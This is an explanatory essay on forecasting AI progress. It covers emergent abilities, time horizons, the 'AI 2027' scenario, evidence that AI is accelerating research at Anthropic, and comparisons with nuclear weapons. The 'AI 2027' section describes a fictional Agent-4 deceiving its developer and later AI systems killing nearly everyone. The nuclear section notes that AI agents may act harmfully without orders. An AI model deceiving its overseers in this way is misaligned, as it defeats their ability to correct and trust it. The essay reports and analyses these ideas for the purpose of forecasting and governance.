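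OpenAI did predict one ability, how often GPT-4 would write correct short programs, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. The forecasts were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and its method required smaller models to solve each problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there would be no trend to extend.

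### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In one of its examples, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes. Scores then jumped in a model with 13 billion weights, which had taken about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations to train. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion weights and about 10^23 operations. A forecast for LaMDA based on GPT-3 would therefore have put the jump at about a fifth of the computing power it actually took.

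Some of these jumps were very large. On one benchmark described in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a model with 6 billion weights scored 1% and one with 13 billion scored 8%, but one with 175 billion scored 80%. People could also misread a model's failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design but 540 billion weights, later passed the test.

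In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. They examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests on which others had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92% of those abilities appeared under two scoring methods, one that required an exact match and one that gave a point only if the model's top choice was right. Neither method gives partial credit, so if the correct answer is 4,912, a model that answers 4,913 gets the same zero as a model that answers 7.

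Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When only exactly correct answers counted, the larger models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. When the researchers instead counted how many characters were wrong in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. By asking many more questions, they also found that even the small models were sometimes exactly right. They then created sudden jumps in image recognition, where nobody had reported any, by counting a success only when a model classified several images correctly in a row.

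If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and mistakes are independent, the chance of completing it is p^20, where p is the chance of getting each step right. As p rises from 80% to 90% to 97%, the chance of completing the task rises from about 1% to 12% to 54%. The table also includes a shorter and a longer task.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | Practically 0% |
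| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.97 | 86% | 54% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Somebody who watched only the 20-step task would think the model had suddenly learned to do it, although its accuracy on each step had been improving all along. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At an accuracy of 0.80 per step, a tester who asked 100 questions would have almost a one in three chance of seeing no successes.

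### When the smooth curve helps a forecaster

The objection explains many past jumps, but it helps predict a new one only if the forecaster knows what steps the task requires. To have a 50% chance of success, a model needs 96.6% accuracy per step on a 20-step task and 99.3% on a 100-step task. A forecaster who mistook a 100-step task for a 20-step one would expect the model to succeed half the time when it was still failing 97% of the time. For many important tasks, nobody can list the steps. For example, no one can measure a model's accuracy on each step of a mathematical proof that has not yet been found.

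The forecaster also has to know how much accuracy each use requires. A hospital that wanted 99% success on a 20-step procedure would have to wait until accuracy per step reached 99.95%. A hacker who can try again after every failure might be satisfied with a 1% success rate for the whole procedure.

Wei and colleagues had already encountered this problem. On six of their tasks, small models gave the right answers increasingly high probabilities well before their scores rose. This showed that the models were improving, but the researchers could not use it to predict the size at which the scores would rise sharply.

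Stanford University's AI institute put part of its account of the work by Schaeffer and colleagues under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, which concerned arithmetic and other short tests that models had already passed. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their paper does not rule out real emergent abilities.

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams and measured the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can rise by any amount, however small. Performance still began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. The choice of metric therefore explains many sudden abilities, but probably not all.

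### Attempts to predict when abilities appear

Smooth improvement is also less common than the successful prediction of GPT-4's loss might suggest. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others it jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Small changes in the set-up also mattered. Performance on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that gave the models fewer answer choices.

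One way around the problem is to make a hard test easy enough that small models can do some of it. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) do this in *Hinted Scaling Laws* by giving models hints, such as part of a worked solution. With a large enough hint, even a weak model sometimes reaches the right answer. The researchers measure accuracy with hints of many sizes, fit a single curve relating accuracy to model size and hint size, and use it to predict how well a larger model will do without a hint.

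They tried this on mathematics problems for schoolchildren, using models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the score of a model with a thousand times as much training. In their best method, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the weaker model's choice of words. This method's forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while the ordinary method's was 13 points too low. Across all the tests and groups of models they report, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

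This is progress, but the largest model in the school mathematics experiment was trained with only about a third as much computation as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. The method also needs a worked solution to every problem, and people who worry about future systems are often thinking of problems that nobody has solved.

These abilities are hard to predict partly because of chance. Training starts from random weights, and researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they don't see how much the starting point matters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of different starting points on sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on sums of 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that could not. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size, but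 the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. The researchers still found two groups when they used a continuous measure of error.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in Pythia, a set of public language models. They studied ten models of each size, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The ability to continue a repeated sequence of numbers appeared at very different points in training, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it. The ability appeared suddenly when a model learned which earlier words to use for its prediction. When the researchers copied these patterns of attention into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version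 could do most of what the later one could.

If chance matters as much in very large models as it does in smaller ones, forecasts should give a probability or a range of dates rather than a fixed size at which an ability will appear. A company that trains one enormous model sees only one of the possible outcomes. But larger models learned these skills more reliably, so at the largest sizes chance may matter less for simple abilities and still matter for the hardest ones.

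### Forecasts with calibrated intervals

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used changes inside a model as an early warning of induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "Lovelace" followed "Ada" earlier, the model predicts "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, explains that induction needs at least two components working together, and that a simpler one, which connects each word with the word before it, develops first. Howe tracked this component during training and treated its appearance as the warning.

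Howe trained 45 tiny models, with at most two layers each, on an artificial language. Thirty were identical except for their random starting points. The other 15 could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, so any alarm in those models would be false.

Howe calibrated forecast intervals on 15 of the 30 models, aiming for them to contain the true outcome 90% of the time, and tested them on the other 15. The intervals were typically 300 training steps wide, and all 15 contained the moment when the ability appeared. The warning came a median of 975 steps before that moment, after roughly 85% of the steps leading up to it. A rule based on the model's loss gave only 50 steps' notice.

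Howe then tested the rule on new models. It was right for all ten with a wider design and for nine of the ten that learned a different artificial language, with no false alarms. These samples are small, but Howe published the rule before training the new models and so could not adjust it to fit them.

Howe also looked for cases where the rule failed and found two. In a language where knowing the previous word was useful in itself, the alarm went off in all ten models that could not acquire induction. Adding a second signal, from the models' behaviour, removed these false alarms. In the other case, halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, more than doubled the wait between alarm and ability. Howe replaced the fixed wait with a ratio. Under the new rule, the ability appears at about 1.19 times the number of steps completed when the alarm went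 off. The resulting intervals were correct in all five new runs.

The results do not extend to the largest models. Howe examined public models from three families, with up to about a billion weights, and found that the warning sign preceded the ability in each. But Howe could not use these models to test the forecasts, because their developers had released only one training run for each set-up.

Howe lists several obstacles to using the method on leading models. Researchers knew what comes before induction, but they do not know this for most of the abilities that worry people, such as designing a pathogen. A company that trains a leading model only once has no comparison models in which the ability cannot appear, so it cannot measure how often its alarm is false. Changing the training method can also disrupt the timing, a problem that would grow if AI sped up AI research and methods changed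 more often.

For now, developers cannot rely on tests of weaker models to reveal every dangerous ability in advance. If an ability grows gradually and somebody measures the right part of it, those tests will detect it early. If weaker models lack the ability altogether, developers will have no warning and no mild failures to learn from. But appearing suddenly does not in itself make an ability dangerous. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) counts 137 emergent abilities on a list by Wei and colleagues, whose detailed examples include unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

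### Abilities that people draw out after training

The C in the scaling law includes only the computing power used in training, but people keep finding ways to get better results from a finished model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. Wei and colleagues found that, on mathematical word problems, this prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion weights, so anyone who had tried it on small models would have concluded that it was useless.

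Further training can have a similar effect. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such training often brings out a model's latent abilities, so models with similar amounts of training computation can perform very differently. Tools can help even without further training. A model that is bad at multiplication will give correct answers as soon as somebody connects it to a calculator.

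Using more computation when a model is run can turn a rare success into a reliable one. In the 20-step task, with a 0.90 chance of success at each step, one attempt succeeds 12% of the time. If attempts are independent, 20 of them will include at least one success more than 90% of the time. This is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked, which is easy for some tasks. A computer can check a proof in Lean, and a hacker can see whether a password opened an account.

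Tests before release show what a model can do with the prompts, tools and computing budget that the testers had. Users may later have better prompts and tools, or more computing power.

### Benchmarks that do not match real work

Forecasters usually predict benchmark scores because benchmarks are easy to mark, but the scores can overstate or understate a model's abilities. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, which could have inflated the model's scores on that benchmark, and left the BIG-Bench results out of its report.

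Scores can also be too low for trivial reasons. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues partly reset a model with half a billion weights and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Some of the retrained models scored close to 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They had not learned to answer in the required format, so their scores barely measured their knowledge.

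Real work differs from benchmarks in ways that are harder to correct. A model that scores 90% on a programming test may still be unable to build a working application, according to Bengio and colleagues. They point out that the software tasks used to measure time horizons leave out much of what makes real projects difficult, such as incomplete information, limited resources and coordination with others. This probably helps explain why the models Hong and colleagues tested did well on clearly defined tasks and worse on those that required judgment.

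More realistic tests are expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs between $3,000 and $5,000 with a leading model. Ten attempts would cost up to $50,000. If the model could succeed one time in a hundred, there would be about a 90% chance that all ten attempts would fail and the test would miss the ability.

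## AI that speeds up AI research: the "AI 2027" scenario and what followed

Sixty years after Good predicted an intelligence explosion, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* how one might happen. They considered it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the decade. Their scenario follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. OpenBrain trains its AI agents mainly to do AI research, so that each agent helps build the next.

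| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's newest system | Speed of research on better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a useful programmer that needs close management | 1.5 times the speed without AI |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, which never stops training | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a better programmer than any human | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human | About 50 times |

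In September 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that Agent-4 has been deceiving the company. A whistleblower leaks the finding in October, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and in 2030 its AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, it slows down and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow, but a small committee ends up with enormous power.

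The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and had a good forecasting record. His 2021 scenario got many things wrong, but he and his colleagues point out that in it he correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

### The authors' dates, and how they moved

Not everyone who wrote "AI 2027" expected superintelligence in 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's was later still.

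Lifland also says that "AI 2027" gave up some plausibility for detail. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has an 11% chance of coming true in full. So whether any one detail turns out right or wrong is weak evidence about the general idea that AI will speed up AI research.

The forecasts behind "AI 2027" have since moved in both directions. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030. In December his organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. *The Guardian* reported the new date for superintelligence as 2034. In April 2026, after stronger coding agents had come out, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding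 from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By October the AI Futures Model's median for superintelligence was mid-2030, according to a study by Jaffe and Sherburn that used the model.

These dates refer to different milestones, so they do not form a single series. The forecasters deserve credit for moving their dates later as well as earlier, unlike the surveys and markets, which have nearly all moved one way. But the same people, using similar methods, changed their dates by years within months, which suggests that none of the dates can be very precise.

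### Time horizons

The original forecast relied heavily on a measure from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the time horizon. METR's researchers timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% in a stricter version. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish an hour-long task in three minutes.

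From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of more recent models, found a doubling time of about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. After seven doublings, a 16-hour horizon would reach about 2,000 hours, a working year. That would take just over four years at the old rate and about two at the new one.

The individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. In February 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is four doublings above the bottom, or 14 months of progress at the faster rate. The interval is wide partly because few of METR's tasks take a person longer than about 16 hours, and this problem gets worse as models improve. The 80% horizon is a stricter measure and much shorter. The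 3.1 hours that the Anthropic model reached in May 2026 is an 80% horizon.

The tasks are mostly coding, which AI companies concentrate on, and a computer can usually check the answers. But in one of METR's own studies, summarised in its *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

The most detailed criticism of "AI 2027" concerned how it extended this trend. One version of its model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, showed that this assumption largely determines the forecast. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. A one-hour horizon grows to 2,000 hours in 31 months, and a one-second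 horizon does so in 41. The forecast therefore barely depends on what today's systems can do, so it doesn't really extend the evidence.

The authors corrected some errors and later replaced the model, but they still had a reason to expect each doubling of AI's time horizon to come faster than the last. Someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require learning to plan. If AI systems ever match people at tasks of every length, their horizon by this measure has no upper limit. The argument makes some acceleration plausible but does not imply that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

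Other critics objected to the plot. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that only the leading company makes progress in the story, while in reality people would use AI to improve their defences against pathogens and hackers.

### A small model of the feedback

Even in a much simpler model than the one in "AI 2027", small changes in the assumptions lead to very different results. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and we measure their ability by how much research they do in a month. Let r be the number of times their ability doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

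One more doubling of ability then requires the total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the researchers are now twice as fast. Dividing by two gives the change in time:

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r - 1) × time for the last doubling

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1 because the difficulty of finding good ideas is then growing faster than the researchers' ability. The table shows the total time if the first doubling takes six months.

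| r | 2 doublings | 5 doublings | 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11 months | 23 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 13 months | 44 months | 148 months |

Ten doublings, which make the systems about a thousand times as able, take less than three years in the top row and more than twelve in the bottom one. Yet after two doublings the rows are only two months apart, far less than the uncertainty in a single time horizon, so someone who watched the first year closely could not tell which row would prove right. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that when growth feeds on itself, margins of error widen so fast that a median forecast may be of little use for making decisions.

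Published estimates of r are too imprecise to help. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. One can also get a rough figure from the past. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the estimates they collect, staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort as a whole tripled each year, the competing estimates of algorithmic progress would imply these values:

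| Estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (first stage of training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.1 |

Researchers studying the same industry over roughly the same years can therefore conclude either that the feedback will fade or that it will explode. All these figures also come from a period when people did most of the research, and r may change once AI systems do it.

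Under Cunningham and colleagues' full condition, an acceleration sustains itself if the product of three factors is above 1: the return to research, how strongly better AI raises research effort, and how strongly better algorithms raise AI's abilities. The small model above assumes that the last two factors are 1.

Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, they calculate that the feedback can sustain itself only if each one-point rise in AI's score makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual increase since coding agents came out has been 9% a point. At the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year, 9% a point would make research a little over three times as productive each year, and 15% would make it seven times as productive. The feedback was therefore probably too weak to sustain itself when they wrote in September 2026, but they found that it was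 getting stronger.

### What could slow the feedback down

The small model leaves out everything researchers need besides ability, including the chips and time to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and coding and six months of waiting for experiments. Researchers who could think and code instantly would still have to wait six months for the experiments, so they would only double the speed.

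How much a shortage of computing power would slow AI research depends on whether researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer this with spending data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They found that more research labour could largely make up for scarce computing power in one version of their analysis, but not in the version that accounted for the growing size of experiments on the largest models.

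Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. AI may improve such things quickly and then run out of easy gains, causing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to a robot that helps pick apples but so far reaches only the low branches. Good training data could run short. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at work that is harder to check. Research would then speed up, but the rest of the economy might change little.

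But the small model also leaves out a feedback loop that speeds up progress. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This loop is slower than the one through algorithms because it requires building data centres, but it is already operating. In July 2026, two of the paper's authors wrote for METR that they did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the brakes on progress and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

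### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to measure how much AI speeds up even a single programmer. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI. METR (2026) repeated the study a year later and thought AI was probably now making developers faster, but considered the new data very weak evidence of how much. Lower pay had changed who took part, and developers who ran several AI agents at once were hard to time.

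Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this meant each researcher was getting more than twice as much done, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

Better evidence comes from inside a company. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic did not pay them for this work. They mainly concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

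The estimate that METR could publish uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

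METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is the best evidence so far that the feedback in "AI 2027" has begun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the feedback several months ahead of the scenario. However, this evidence does not show that r is above 1, because one would also expect a one-off doubling of speed early in a growth spurt.

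Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster progress would make the problem worse. But Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would need to choose between the rows of the table. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

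The public and private versions of an earlier Anthropic report also differed. In the public version, from August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). One of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. Both versions were defensible, but readers of the public one would have inferred a lower number.

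This mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

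Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They acknowledge that companies are reluctant to publish figures on it, because a company that does so alone may help its competitors and attract regulators. They suggest that companies agree on common measures, which would at least make the figures comparable.

### Whether AI has research judgment

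Research involves writing code, but also deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill researchers call taste. If AI systems lack it, people will remain a bottleneck however fast the systems write code.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of this skill with eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments on a single chip, with at most 40 hours of computing per run. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts. At least two experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt served as the standard.

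The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time to get an equally good result. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

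By contrast, the quality of the models' final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Both findings can be true, because scores tend to climb quickly at first and then level off. A model that finishes only slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. Which measure matters more depends on whether AI research is short of computing time or of better ideas.

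None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so this doesn't show that AI cannot invent. The models had a clearer weakness in judging whether a result was real. The best human experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

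The problems were also tidier than real research because each had a quick, reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts' level. The drop was not statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts had been able to see their scores. No one had to choose which problem to work on, though that choice may be the hardest part of research taste.

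When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that improving research taste alone would be enough to keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend from eight small problems holds for research on the largest models, so the result mainly shows how much the forecast depends on one uncertain input.

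### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Predictions about AI's progress can affect that progress, whereas predicting an eclipse does not affect the moon. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read "AI 2027". A politician who believes the scenario might support a slowdown, which would make its dates too early. Another might conclude that China will soon have superintelligence and urge American companies to hurry, which would make the scenario more likely. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, which give the likely outcome under each of several policies. A government that is given only a 20% chance of some event cannot tell whether its actions would change that figure.

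Anthropic has since deliberately slowed down a little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Smaller experiments would continue, but Anthropic would not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

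The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. A six-week delay can have such a small effect because most research continues, both at other companies and in Anthropic's own smaller-scale work. Final training runs may also use only a small share of research computing. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts that share at 10% for OpenAI in 2024.

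The 14-day wait could matter more if AI research accelerates. In the small model with r at 1.25, the first doubling takes six months and the tenth takes less than two. If each doubling required one new AI model, the wait would lengthen the first doubling by about 8% and the tenth by more than a quarter. A company could also abandon the rule when it began to cause the most delay.

Deliberate delays make forecasts harder to judge afterwards. If dangerous capabilities arrive in 2032, people who predicted 2028 can say that their warnings slowed progress, and nobody will be able to check what would have happened without them. Estimating a delay's effect in advance limits how much of the error it can be used to explain. Anthropic's six-week training delay could account for only a few days of a four-year error, by the AI Futures Project's own figures.

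## Nuclear weapons: the closest precedent and the war that did not come

People who predicted nuclear war are hard to judge. The war has not come, but nobody can rerun the Cold War without their warnings to see whether it would have. Critics of AI warnings treat the fear of nuclear war as a false alarm, while many people who worry about AI study nuclear history for ways to control AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Many of these works justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm.

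### Which differences make AI harder to manage

A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium that only a large industrial effort can produce. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the billions of dollars and years of work this takes limited the weapons to a few countries, which helped governments reach agreements. Nine countries have them today. Private companies train the leading AI models, also at great expense, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology almost from the start. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that finished models also spread cheaply once somebody releases their weights. A stolen model needs only computers to run on, whereas a country that obtained a stolen bomb design in 1945 still had to build the factories.

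Soviet spies stole key ideas from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Hatz reports that Ord takes this as a warning to AI developers who plan to leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system. Even with wartime security, their ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind, so they would have little time for safety work.

Arms inspectors can measure nuclear weapons from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same in its canister. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No existing instrument can show whether an AI model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that researchers can examine a model's internals, but not yet well enough to produce evidence that all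 experts would accept.

Inspectors could count chips instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that advanced chips, like nuclear material, are expensive and come from a few suppliers. Chips are harder to detect, though, because they give off no radiation. One of the works in Hatz's review argues that inspectors could still verify an AI treaty about as well as they have verified nuclear ones, if they concentrated on chips and developed their methods in advance. But the nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has gaps, and AI is developing much faster than that system did.

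Nuclear deterrence works by making leaders fear retaliation, and the weapons are launched only if someone gives the order. An AI agent can take harmful actions that nobody ordered, and threats may not deter it. Governments could still deter each other, however. Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues have proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each state holds back from racing to superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

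A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but it can't separate AI's military and civilian uses so easily, because a model that repairs flaws in software can also find flaws to exploit. Limiting AI would therefore reduce a country's prosperity as well as its military power. In this respect AI is more like the aeroplane than the nuclear bomb. Baldwin (1932), in *A Fear for the Future*, told the British parliament that abolishing the world's air forces would not be enough, because airliners were potential bombers.

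AI looks easier to defend against than nuclear weapons. Nobody has a reliable defence against thousands of warheads that arrive within about half an hour. People can repair the software that an AI system might attack, restrict the materials it would need to make a pathogen, and use other AI systems to help. They can also learn from the failures of weak AI systems, whereas even a small nuclear war would be a catastrophe.

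On balance, AI seems harder to manage than nuclear weapons. Controls on chips work best before a model is finished, and defences work best against systems no more capable than the defenders. Governments agreed after Hiroshima that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but there is no such agreement about AI. Even with that agreement, the first American plan for international control failed in 1946, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve America's lead. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, each superpower could destroy the other.

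### Predictions that civilisation would end

Before the atomic bomb, people had similar fears about the bomber. Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader and a senior British minister, told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". He reasoned that the defenders of a large city would have to divide the sky into sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles, often full of cloud, and could never fly enough aircraft to find the attackers. He told young people not to blame the old when the next war came and "European civilization is wiped out, as it will be".

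The war came seven years later. In 1937 British planners expected that 60 days of German bombing would kill 600,000 people, but bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war. Baldwin's calculation had assumed that pilots would have to search the sky, but by 1940 radar could show them where to look. In March 1936 a member of parliament asked Baldwin, by then prime minister, about his claim. Baldwin replied that there had been "valuable progress" which he could not disclose, according to Hansard's *air defence*, part of the official record of debates. He was partly right, because many bombers did get through and burned Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo. But European civilisation survived a war that killed tens of millions of people.

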